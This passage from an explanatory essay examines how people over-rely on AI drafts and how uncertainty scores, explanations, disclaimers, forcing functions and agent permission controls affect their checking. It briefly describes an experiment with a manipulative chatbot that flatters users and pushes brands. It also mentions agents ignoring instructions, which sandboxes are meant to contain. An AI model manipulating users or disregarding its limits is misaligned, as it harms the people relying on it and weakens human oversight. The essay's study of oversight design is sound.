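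Welzel and Vincent then built an editor that shows writers these measures as they type. In a trial with four students, it seemed to make them more aware of what they were reusing. That could prompt a writer to reconsider a borrowed phrase, but the trial was too small to show whether the editor changes what people write.

Role tracing marks text as the model produces it. In *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (Chang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the model first classifies the user's request as editing existing text or creating new text. Each role has its own list, containing a random half of the tokens (words and word fragments) the model can write. As it writes, the model favours tokens from the list for its current role. Someone who has the lists can later count how many tokens in the finished text come from each one. If 130 of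 200 tokens come from the "creating" list, where chance would give about 100, the AI very probably created the text. If neither list is over-represented, the method classes the text as human-written.

Chang and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 and a small version of Llama 3, and report that it could distinguish the roles and withstand some alteration of the text. It works only if the company running the model cooperates and the text is reasonably long. In a ten-token sentence, eight or more tokens would come from a given list by chance about 5% of the time, so the method can't reliably mark the overuse sentence by itself. The two roles are also crude. For example, summarising counts as editing, although a summary can leave out an important symptom.

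Even a perfect trace of who wrote a text would not show who made the decisions in it. A doctor might examine a patient's arm, diagnose overuse, decide on ibuprofen, and ask the software to turn "overuse, ibuprofen" into a message. The trace would show that AI wrote the text, although the doctor made every decision in it.

The opposite case is harder to detect. The doctor reads "the elbow pain most likely comes from overuse", closes the draft and types "You have probably strained your arm by working it too hard." The two sentences share no words, and the model chose none of the tokens in the doctor's sentence, so role tracing would class it as human-written. A measure of similarity in meaning might detect the match, but it would give the same score to a doctor who had reached that diagnosis without seeing the draft. A baseline can show how much a suggestion influenced a group on average, but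 not where one doctor's idea came from. To find that out, the clinic would need a record of what the doctor thought before seeing the draft, as in Liu's dermatology data.

### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets out four duties to inform people about AI. Some fall on providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and others on deployers, the organisations that use it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain these duties but are not legally binding.

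| Duty | Who must act | Would it cover the elbow reply? |
|---|---|---|
| Inform people that they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious | Provider | Only for the doctor, unless the software answers the patient directly |
| Mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect | Provider | Probably, because the software generates new text |
| Inform people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Deployer | No |
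| Disclose deepfakes, and AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | No, because the message is private |

All four duties applied by 5 December 2026. They took effect on 2 August, but providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to mark their output, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The other duties had no such delay, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Standard editing is exempt from the marking duty, and SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* gives spelling and grammar correction as examples. If the doctor wrote the reply and the software only fixed the spelling, the provider would not have to mark it.

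The Act therefore does little to help the doctor, who already knows that software wrote the draft, or the patient, who may never find out. Its four duties are about whether AI is present, and none requires anyone to show which sentence is an inference, what that inference is based on, or who decided to recommend ibuprofen.

Article 50 comes closest to addressing human checking in one of its exemptions. A deployer doesn't have to disclose AI-generated text on a matter of public interest if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* explains that the review must be substantive and that any material change by AI after sign-off cancels the exemption. If the clinic published an AI-written page of public health advice and a doctor reviewed it properly, the page could appear without a label.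 Readers then couldn't tell it from a page that a doctor wrote alone, although research cited by Kusters and colleagues found that readers still want to know where such text came from. The clinic could tell them voluntarily, with a line such as "Drafted with AI, checked by Dr Meyer on 3 December".

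## Confidence scores, sources and explanations as signals of when to stop trusting

To decide whether to phone the patient, the doctor needs to know how likely the software's inference of overuse is to be wrong. A note saying that the software inferred it doesn't show this, because the note applies equally to good and bad inferences. Designers have tried confidence scores, explanations, links to sources and plain warnings. In experiments, many of these changed how readily people accepted AI answers but did not make people much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

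### How software estimates its own uncertainty

A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Software can turn these probabilities into a score for each word. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) calculates a word's uncertainty by averaging the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, converting the result back into a probability and subtracting it from 1. If the model writes "overuse" as "over", with a probability of 50%, and "use", with a probability of 98%, the resulting probability is 70% and the uncertainty is 30%.

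These scores require almost no extra computation, because the model computes the probabilities anyway. But they measure uncertainty about the next word, which may differ from uncertainty about the fact. If the model could equally well have written "strain", "overuse" gets a high uncertainty score even though the two words mean much the same to the patient. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that correctly calls Marie Curie a Polish physicist, where "physicist" gets a moderate uncertainty score only because the word was hard to predict.

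Developers can also prompt the model to rate its confidence, for instance from 0 to 100. The rating is easy to read and can cover a single step or a whole reply, but it tends to be too high. When Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues had a model judge whether its own claims were true, it favoured "true" for 93.8% of them.

A method that takes more computation is to ask the same question many times, with some randomness, and check whether the answers agree. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues generated 20 extra answers to each question and used a language model to judge whether each one supported or contradicted each claim in the original answer. A claim's uncertainty is the number of answers that contradict it divided by the number that either support or contradict it. If the clinic's software writes 20 more replies to the elbow patient, and 12 give overuse as the cause, three give another cause and five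 don't mention a cause, the uncertainty of the overuse claim is 3/15, or 20%.

Repeating a question exposes only the errors that vary from one answer to the next. In the film experiments, the model named three different animals as Asenath's pet, so anyone who saw all three answers would have known that at least two were wrong. If the model had answered "monkey" every time, the answers would have shown no uncertainty. Likewise, if the patient mentions playing tennis, all 20 replies may give overuse as the cause even though the elbow is infected. More replies would not help, because they would come from the same model and the same incomplete message.

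Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge this blind spot, and their data show roughly how large it is. Five people checked 2,000 claims. In the group with the lowest uncertainty, 5.8% of claims were still wrong, compared with 87.6% in the group with the highest.

Generating 20 extra answers takes time, so the researchers trained a small add-on called SpanUQ to predict from the model's internal activity how much the answers would disagree, which means it has the same blind spot. They compared SpanUQ with other signals on the claims people had checked, 18.6% of which were wrong. The table converts their results into what a reader would find by checking the 20 most uncertain claims out of 100.

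| Signal | Wrong claims among the 20 checked | Wrong claims among the other 80 |
|---|---|---|
| SpanUQ | 10.2 | 8.4 |
| Word probabilities | 6.4 | 12.2 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 5.7 | 12.9 |
| Stated confidence | 5.5 | 13.1 |
| Random choice | 3.7 | 14.9 |

The comparison puts agreement and stated confidence at a disadvantage, because the researchers used them to score whole answers and gave every claim in an answer the same score. They also used a small model, Qwen3-14B, and larger models may produce different results. Still, the best signal missed 45% of the errors, and about half of the claims it flagged were actually correct. SpanUQ also needs access to the model's internal activity, which customers of commercial AI services usually don't have.

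### Why calibration is not enough

Suppose an AI answers 66% of questions correctly and reports 66% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check. Another AI reports 45% confidence whenever it is right and 40% whenever it is wrong. It is badly calibrated, but anyone who noticed the pattern could tell all its right answers from its wrong ones.

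Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use the term "metacognitive sensitivity" for how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. They measure it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. This probability is 0.5 for an uninformative signal and 1 for a perfect one. Developers can often fix calibration afterwards by rescaling the scores, but this doesn't improve sensitivity because the scores stay in the same order.

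A sensitive signal lets people apply Liao's comparison to each answer instead of to the AI's average performance. Let *m* be the AI's overall accuracy and *h* the person's. The person follows the AI when its confidence is above some level and decides alone when it is below. If a share *t* of the AI's right answers and a share *f* of its wrong ones are above that level, the person's expected accuracy is

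*mt* + *h*[*m*(1 − *t*) + (1 − *m*)(1 − *f*)].

The first part counts the right answers the person takes from the AI, and the second counts the cases the person gets right alone. This assumes that the person is equally accurate on questions the AI gets right and questions it gets wrong.

Suppose the AI is right 66% of the time and the person 55%. If the signal is useless, the person can do no better than follow the AI every time and get 66% right. A perfect signal (*t* = 1, *f* = 0) raises this to 0.66 + 0.55 × 0.34, or about 85%. With a perfect signal, even an AI that is right only 55% of the time would bring the person to about 80%, compared with 66% for the more accurate AI with a useless signal. The signal has little value if the person would almost never be right alone, because they should then follow the AI whatever its confidence.

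Li and Steyvers tested this with 110 people, who watched three-second animations of coloured dots and judged which of four colours was most common. After answering, they saw an AI's answer and its confidence, could change their own answer, and then learned the correct one. Each person did this 100 times with one of five AI assistants.

| AI's accuracy | AI's sensitivity | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
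|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

The least accurate AI helped people significantly more than the three more accurate ones, whose confidence scores were worse at picking out errors. A clinic choosing between two systems should therefore compare how many errors each makes and how well its confidence scores pick them out.

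However, the experiment was a favourable test, because a sensitivity of 0.99 is nearly perfect and participants learned the right answer after every round, so they could work out what the AI's confidence meant. That feedback is also why the result is compatible with the theorem of Peng and colleagues. The theorem covers fixed rules that have no record of past outcomes, and a doctor who never hears how the elbow turned out has no such record either.

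### Doubt expressed in words

Chatbots can also express doubt in words. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". The figures are all multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, but the differences are far too large to be chance. A model that hedged on right answers could easily lead people to reject them.

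Whether a hedge is in the first person may also affect how much users rely on an answer. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) studied people who looked up medical information with an AI search engine. According to Villavicencio and colleagues, a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while an impersonal statement of uncertainty was less effective.

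### Marking words, steps or whole answers

A single hedge or confidence score for a whole reply does not show which part is doubtful. More detailed marks should in principle help, so Villavicencio and colleagues tested three levels of detail. Their 192 participants, 48 in each of four groups, had used language models before but did not work in medicine, and nearly all had a university degree.

Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with the help of prepared AI answers, half of them wrong. They could follow the links in an answer or search Google from the same screen. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw one of these displays:

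- words shaded in red according to their probabilities, with a control for hiding the less uncertain ones
- a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with an uncertainty score based on the model's stated confidence
- a bar showing the model's stated uncertainty about the whole answer

| What the display marked | People accepted right answers | People accepted wrong answers | Accuracy of people's final answers |
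|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Words | 89% | 57% | 65% |
| Reasoning steps | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |

Marking words in red raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Acceptance rose by about six percentage points for both right and wrong answers, so people did not get better at telling them apart. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the marks provided "local reassurance". Readers who see a few red words may assume the rest is reliable, even though a model can give high probabilities to every word of a false sentence. Some participants used the red words to decide what to check, while others found them distracting.

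Marking reasoning steps left agreement almost unchanged but reduced outside checking. People who saw the marks followed links on 31.8% of the questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without marks, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Some of them may have treated the diagram as an independent check, even though the same model had produced the answer, the arguments and the scores.

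On a more favourable interpretation, the diagram may have helped people choose what to check. People who saw it checked wrong answers more often than right ones, while the group without marks showed no significant difference. The people who saw the diagram also reached about the same accuracy with less checking. Counting on this help would be risky with a model that is confidently wrong.

The bar for the whole answer had no significant effect on agreement or checking, but it made people slightly less confident in their own answers (4.09 out of 5, compared with 4.25 without marks). None of the displays changed accuracy significantly.

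The answers came from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and the researchers deliberately did not pick answers for having good uncertainty scores. Newer models might provide more informative scores. The three displays also differed in both level of detail and type of score, since the word marks used probabilities and the other two used stated confidence. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of adding readily available scores to a screen than about how detailed the display should be.

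### Explanations for and against an answer

An explanation should help a reader find the mistake in a wrong answer, but it can also make the answer more convincing. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied people who could follow an explanation but usually could not solve the problem themselves. The participants were secondary school graduates, and each judged eight AI answers to difficult physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

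Each of the five groups had about 25 people. One group saw only the answers, and the others saw one of four kinds of explanation. A reasoning trace is the long text that some models generate before giving an answer. Many companies show users only a summary of it.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
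| Reasons supporting the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Reasons for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |

People who saw reasons for and against the answer accepted wrong answers least often, and they accepted right answers more often than people who saw no explanation. But the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers was just as large for people who saw the full reasoning trace, and both groups judged 60.4% of the answers correctly. These figures don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only two-sided reasons helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Two-sided reasons still have an advantage, because people accepted wrong answers less often, and that mistake is more dangerous than rejecting a right answer.

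Each percentage in the table comes from only about 100 judgments, and the main comparison has no significance tests. Acceptance of wrong answers rose from 54.2% to 58.0% with supporting reasons, but that is a difference of about four judgments and could easily be chance. Larger experiments give stronger evidence against one-sided explanations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions and found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

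People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to its value. In 83.0% of cases, participants in the study by Palod and colleagues said the supporting reasons helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the full traces. But a different model had written the supporting reasons after the first model gave its answer, so they could not show how the first model had reached it.

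A two-sided explanation for the elbow might be that recent tennis makes overuse likely, while swelling or fever would suggest an infection. This would remind the doctor to ask about a fever. But a model can produce an argument against almost any statement, including a correct one. Among people who said they knew how to solve a problem, those who saw only the answer judged 80.0% of the answers correctly, compared with 61.5% for those who saw reasons on both sides. These groups were very small, but a competent doctor might similarly begin to doubt a correct diagnosis.

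### Sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues also found that when answers included links to sources, people relied more on right answers and less on wrong ones, though explanations increased reliance on right answers more than links did. Reliance on wrong answers also fell when the explanation contradicted itself. The evidence on contradictions is weaker, because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one and the researchers had not added them deliberately.

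Sources and explanations both made people more confident in their answers and less likely to ask follow-up questions. A link can therefore reassure people who never open it. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites research in which users tended to trust answers with references, even invented or irrelevant ones, but usually trusted the answers less after checking the references.

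A link also helps only if the source establishes the claim. A link from the sentence about overuse to a medical page on tennis elbow would show that overuse can cause elbow pain, but not that it caused this patient's pain. On the screen, that link could look as reassuring as the one from the blood test to the laboratory report.

### Disclaimers, highlighting and implicit answers

Many chatbots carry a general warning that they can make mistakes. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared this kind of warning with two other ways to make people more careful. In the study, 400 people each answered two logic questions from law school admissions tests and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers selected the advice on the logic questions so that half of it was wrong.

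One group saw plain advice with an explanation. Another saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third saw the words the model was uncertain about highlighted in red or pink. The last group received an "implicit answer", which gave the reasoning but left them to work out the conclusion.

The table shows the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

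| Form of the advice | People switched to right advice | People switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting and implicit answers significantly reduced overreliance. People also followed less of the right advice, but that decrease was not statistically significant. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice people followed (*p* = 0.04).

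That is a surprisingly good result for a one-sentence disclaimer, but it could be due to chance. The researchers made twelve such comparisons across the two tasks, counting three measures of reliance on the bean estimates, and only this one was significant. Final accuracy on the logic questions did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants also saw the disclaimer only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a warning that never changes.

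*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people deal with false AI statements and finds that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. This is unsurprising, because such a warning, like the "Made with AI" banner, is the same on right and wrong answers.

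In the bean task, people followed even helpful advice less often when it was harder to use. The implicit answers left out the last calculation. People who received them moved their estimates towards helpful advice 67% of the time, compared with 91% for plain advice, and towards unhelpful advice 57% of the time, compared with 85%. They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had taken for their first estimate. Some probably decided that improving their guess wasn't worth doing the arithmetic.

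Implicit answers act as a forcing function, an interface step that makes people think before they accept an output. They gave people more work but no new information about whether the advice was right. Highlighting added information, but Bo and colleagues did not tell participants that the colours came from word probabilities. Participants who saw the highlights rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than those who saw plain advice.

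### When a signal is worth acting on

A warning about a possible error is useful if checking the claim is worth the effort. Suppose a claim has probability *p* of being wrong, a check has probability *q* of revealing the error, and the error would cause a loss *L*. The check is worthwhile if *pqL* is greater than *c*, the value of the time and effort it takes. An informative signal raises *p* for the claims it flags and lowers it for the rest, so people can focus on the checks most likely to matter.

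About 51% of the claims SpanUQ flagged were wrong, compared with 10.5% of the others. If the clinic's drafts had the same error rates, and a five-minute phone call always settled whether a claim was right, the doctor would find an error about every 10 minutes by checking flagged claims, every 27 minutes by checking claims at random, and every 48 minutes by checking unflagged claims. The doctor would still have reason to check an unflagged claim if a mistake could seriously harm the patient.

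Reading and checking the AI's output must also take less effort than doing the task without the AI. If a doctor can write a reply in four minutes but needs six to read the draft, interpret its marks and follow up on them, the marks have made using the draft slower than writing without it. People under pressure may nevertheless skip the marks and send the draft instead of starting from scratch. Bo and colleagues point to earlier research in which people did not engage with explanations that were more demanding than the task itself.

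This helps explain why sources tend to work better than explanations. Blanchard and colleagues argue that sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. Sources still help little when readers can't interpret them, because *q* is then low. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, one participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of the medical questions right.

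The note that the software hasn't checked the medication list would be a good signal to question the ibuprofen advice if it linked to that list. The doctor could look for a blood thinner in a few seconds and would know that taking ibuprofen with one is dangerous. A patient who received the draft directly could open the same list and still not recognize the danger.

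## Making people judge before they accept or approve

A link to the medication list protects the patient only if the doctor opens it. A doctor with forty messages waiting can send a draft without looking at any of its links or warnings. Designers can make this harder with forcing functions, which are steps that require some thought before the doctor can send the draft. These steps take time on every case, including the many in which the AI is right, and experimental results are mixed on how much they help.

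### Six forcing functions and their costs

Long before AI, doctors used forcing functions such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", in which they pause before settling on a diagnosis. The table shows how six kinds of forcing function could work for the sentence about overuse.

| Forcing function | What the doctor does | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Answering first | Picks a likely cause, then sees the AI's answer | A full judgment on every message |
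| Delay | Waits 30 seconds for the draft | 20 minutes for 40 messages, whether or not the doctor spends them thinking |
| Advice on request | Presses a button to see the draft | A click, plus any good advice the doctor never asks for |
| Partial solution | Reads part of the AI's reasoning and works out the rest | Extra work even when the AI is right |
| Questions about assumptions | Names something the draft takes for granted, such as that the patient has no fever | Time to reread the draft and the message |
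| Evidence without a recommendation | Proposes possible causes and weighs the evidence on each | A lot of thought, with no answer to fall back on |

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared designs that showed an AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately with designs that made people answer first, wait 30 seconds or press a button to see the suggestion. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and picked a replacement with a similar flavour. The AI was simulated, and it identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals.

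| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing functions reduced overreliance, but people who used them still did much worse on the AI's mistakes than people without AI. They also did no better over all the meals. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, this implies that accuracy on the other meals fell from about 72% to 67%. Part of the drop in overreliance therefore came from people accepting fewer suggestions, both right and wrong. The three forcing functions did not differ significantly from one another, so a clinic has no reason, based on this experiment, to choose the most laborious one.

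People in this experiment found the forcing functions more complex, but they wanted to use the system often only slightly less (3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78), and that difference was not significant. These ratings support a weaker claim than the experiment's well-known finding that people disliked the designs that helped them most. The evidence for a trade-off between liking a design and performing well with it is correlational. People who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong, but people who trust AI readily might show this pattern with any design. Either way, a clinic that chose its software by asking doctors which version they liked could end up with the one that lets the most errors through.

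Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether the benefit depended on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Forcing functions helped people with high and low scores by similar amounts when they chose which ingredient to remove. For the complete decision, which also included choosing a replacement, only people with high scores improved significantly.

### Answering first, asking for advice and finishing the AI's work

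Unlike a delay, answering first leaves a record of what the doctor thought before seeing the draft. But it can also make people cling to a wrong first answer, as Liu's dermatology participants usually did. In a version that takes less effort, the doctor would choose between "overuse", "something else" and "can't tell" before the diagnosis appears. The "can't tell" option matters because people in the film experiments almost stopped admitting they didn't know once they could consult an AI.

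When an AI gives advice only on request, people who already know the answer can skip it. But unpaid participants in the film experiments asked for advice on nearly every question, so having to ask did little to limit their use of it. In *Passing the Buck to AI* (2025), 810 people judged whether statements about food were facts or myths and could choose to see ChatGPT's decision and explanation. How they used it varied with how they usually make decisions. A doctor who tends to pass decisions to others might ask for the AI's advice on the very cases that need an independent judgment.

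A partial explanation leaves some of the work to the user, to make them think before accepting an answer. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong and colleagues, 2025), 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Each person saw a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. According to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

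### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) may explain why full explanations sometimes help. A person given an AI answer can accept it, check it or do the task alone. Accepting takes almost no effort but risks a mistake. Checking is worthwhile only if it takes much less effort than doing the task, and if being right is worth that effort. In many earlier experiments, reading the explanation took about as much work as solving the problem, so people had little reason to read it.

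To test this, Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. People could find the exit in a small maze almost as easily as they could check the route, but in a large maze checking was far easier.

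The first study, with 340 people, used mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 and 50 by 50 squares. The highlighted route reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to help in the medium-sized mazes too, so an explanation may have to save people a lot of effort before they change what they do. In later studies, overreliance fell more when the explanation was easier to check, such as a highlighted route instead of written directions like "left, up, right". Overreliance also fell when a right answer earned more money, which fits the effect of payment in the film experiments.

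On this account, a forcing function works by making acceptance take more time or effort. A 30-second wait removes the time the doctor would have saved by accepting immediately, and answering first makes the doctor do most of the task. An explanation that is easy to check instead reduces the effort of checking, without slowing the doctor down on every correct draft. Designers should therefore try to make checking easier before they add a compulsory step. For the ibuprofen advice, that means putting the patient's current medicines beside the sentence.

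The mazes were an ideal case, though, because a mistake always showed up as a route through a wall. An explanation that blames the elbow pain on overuse can be coherent and easy to read even if the joint is infected. No layout makes that inference easy to check, so it is a better place for a forcing function than the ibuprofen.

### Questions about what a plan assumes

Software that does longer tasks often shows a plan before or alongside its work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions on such plans with 214 people, who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews. The researchers planted an error in three of the plans, such as leaving out an essential step, and the drafts repeated it.

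People in the control group only pressed "Proceed" before giving their final assessment. The others had to answer one or both of these kinds of question:

- **Assumptions:** The user picks a step in the plan and says what the AI must have assumed, either by choosing from a list or by writing an answer.
- **What if:** The user picks the most critical step and says what would happen if it failed or changed.

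Overreliance was lowest with the assumption questions and highest with the what-if questions, and the difference was significant. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the comparison does not show that either type of question is better than a plain button.

A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between tasks and participants, appears to contradict even this: people who answered the assumption questions had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback. But this analysis ranks the four groups in exactly the opposite order from the raw figures. It also shows people being more accurate on the plans with errors, while the raw figures show them being less accurate. Both reversals would occur if the model had been predicting inaccurate feedback instead of accurate feedback. If so, the analysis would strengthen the case for the assumption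 questions, but only a correction or a new experiment can settle the matter.

Here too, people's opinions were a poor guide to what worked. According to the abstract, users found the what-if questions more helpful. But answering both kinds of question was rated highest, and the ratings for what-if questions alone and assumption questions alone did not differ significantly. Answering both was more mentally demanding than answering only the assumption questions, and it did not lead to lower overreliance.

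Interviews with 12 other people suggest how asking about assumptions can help. One person skimmed a draft and didn't know where to start checking. When asked about assumptions, they went back to a step in the plan and noticed that the AI had assumed access to information missing from the source. The elbow draft similarly assumes that the patient has no fever and takes no blood thinner. If the same software wrote both the draft and the list of assumptions, as GPT-4o did with the plans in the experiment, the list might leave these out, and the doctor would have to think of the fever unaided.

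### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes that software should usually stop recommending answers for difficult decisions. Miller imagines two friends who give advice, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to do and then justifies it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you have in mind, gives you the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you suggest. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster.

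Miller calls software that works like Prudence "evaluative AI". The doctor might enter "overuse" and "infection" as possible causes and see the evidence for and against each. This evidence would come without the software's own answer, unlike the two-sided explanations that Palod and colleagues tested.

Miller argues that people can't follow or fixate on a recommendation they never see. He also draws on research by Klein and colleagues, which suggests that experts use intuition to arrive at a few likely explanations, then look for evidence for or against each one. An ordinary AI explanation interrupts this process by making the doctor work out why the software's answer was "overuse", while evaluative AI keeps the doctor's attention on the elbow.

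The approach works poorly if the doctor never thinks of infection. Miller allows the software to narrow the options to a manageable set, and the tool in *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) shows evidence for and against several possible diagnoses of a skin lesion. But choosing which options and evidence to show can steer a person almost as much as a recommendation. Miller also limits the proposal to medium- and high-stakes decisions that are infrequent enough to leave time for thought. A doctor with forty messages could use it to diagnose a puzzling elbow, but probably not to handle every request to move an appointment.

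*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes two experiments that compared this approach with a recommendation plus an explanation, and with an explanation alone. People given evidence for and against each option made more accurate decisions and overrelied less than those given recommendations, though they underrelied slightly more. They took no longer to decide, according to *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024). They also relied more on the evidence shown than on their own background knowledge. This conflicts somewhat with Miller's hope of making better use of human expertise, because faulty evidence could mislead them just as a faulty recommendation would.

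In a related experiment, *Just Following AI Orders*, participants chose whether to send medical help or the police to mental health emergencies. Without advice, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased algorithm recommended what to do, both clinicians and non-experts chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the algorithm only flagged features of the situation, their decisions stayed unbiased.

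### Compulsory steps that did not help

Forcing functions did less well against biased recommendations in a similar setting. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Vejandla and colleagues, in which 373 people made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies. None of the three forcing functions reduced the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced, and they failed particularly among people with a low need for cognition. One possible reason is that bias is a pattern across many cases, so someone who thinks hard about a single patient may still find a biased recommendation plausible.

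Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared a warning alone with a warning that people had to answer in writing. Their software monitored conversations with a chatbot and warned users about manipulation, such as flattery or pushing a particular brand. The 150 participants planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a manipulative chatbot. Without a warning, they followed 71.7% of its manipulative recommendations. A warning at the right moment lowered this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply, the figure was 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other two.

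With only 30 people per group, the experiment can't show that the written reply did harm. But it gives no sign that writing a reply helped more than the warning alone, which already told people where to look. Having to write may even have distracted them from the conversation, although Poonsiriwong and colleagues did not measure attention.

A compulsory step can also leave people comfortable with not checking. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Usable Is Not Enough*, built CoSLR, a system that helps researchers review the scientific literature. It has three checkpoints, where the researcher must approve the search strategy, select the papers and approve the final report. After 63 people had used it for about 15 minutes, 35% rated their trust in its summaries without additional human checking at 4 or 5 out of 5. These people also tended to expect larger time savings.

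The survey measured trust, not reliance, so some respondents may have checked the summaries anyway. It also had no version without checkpoints for comparison. Still, the result shows why a hospital can't treat a record of completed checkpoints as evidence that anyone checked the summaries.

### Approving what an agent does

Careless approval becomes more dangerous when software can act as well as write. Suppose the clinic replaces its drafting software with an agent that opens records, books x-rays, updates medication lists and sends replies. The doctor could approve its plan, approve each step or set limits in advance.

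Approving a plan takes one decision before anything has happened, but the agent writes the plan before it has seen everything in the record. A plan to "answer the patient and arrange any tests needed" leaves the important judgment for later. People may also skip the plan and go straight to the result. Of the 12 people Ghosh and colleagues interviewed, five went to the draft first and only four began with the plan.

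Approving each step lets the doctor see exactly what the agent is about to do. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by default needs the user's approval for higher-impact actions, such as editing files and running commands, but can read files freely. Approving every step means frequent interruptions, and a step may look harmless on its own even if the full sequence is harmful.

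If the software enforces limits set in advance, the doctor avoids most of these interruptions. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) distinguishes instructions, which are only preferences, from permission rules, which are controls, and from sandboxes, which are boundaries that the operating system enforces. The clinic's agent might misread or ignore the instruction "never change the medication list", but it can't change the list if its account has no permission to edit it. But these limits can't assess content, so a rule that allows the agent to write to patients can't check whether the ibuprofen in the message is safe.

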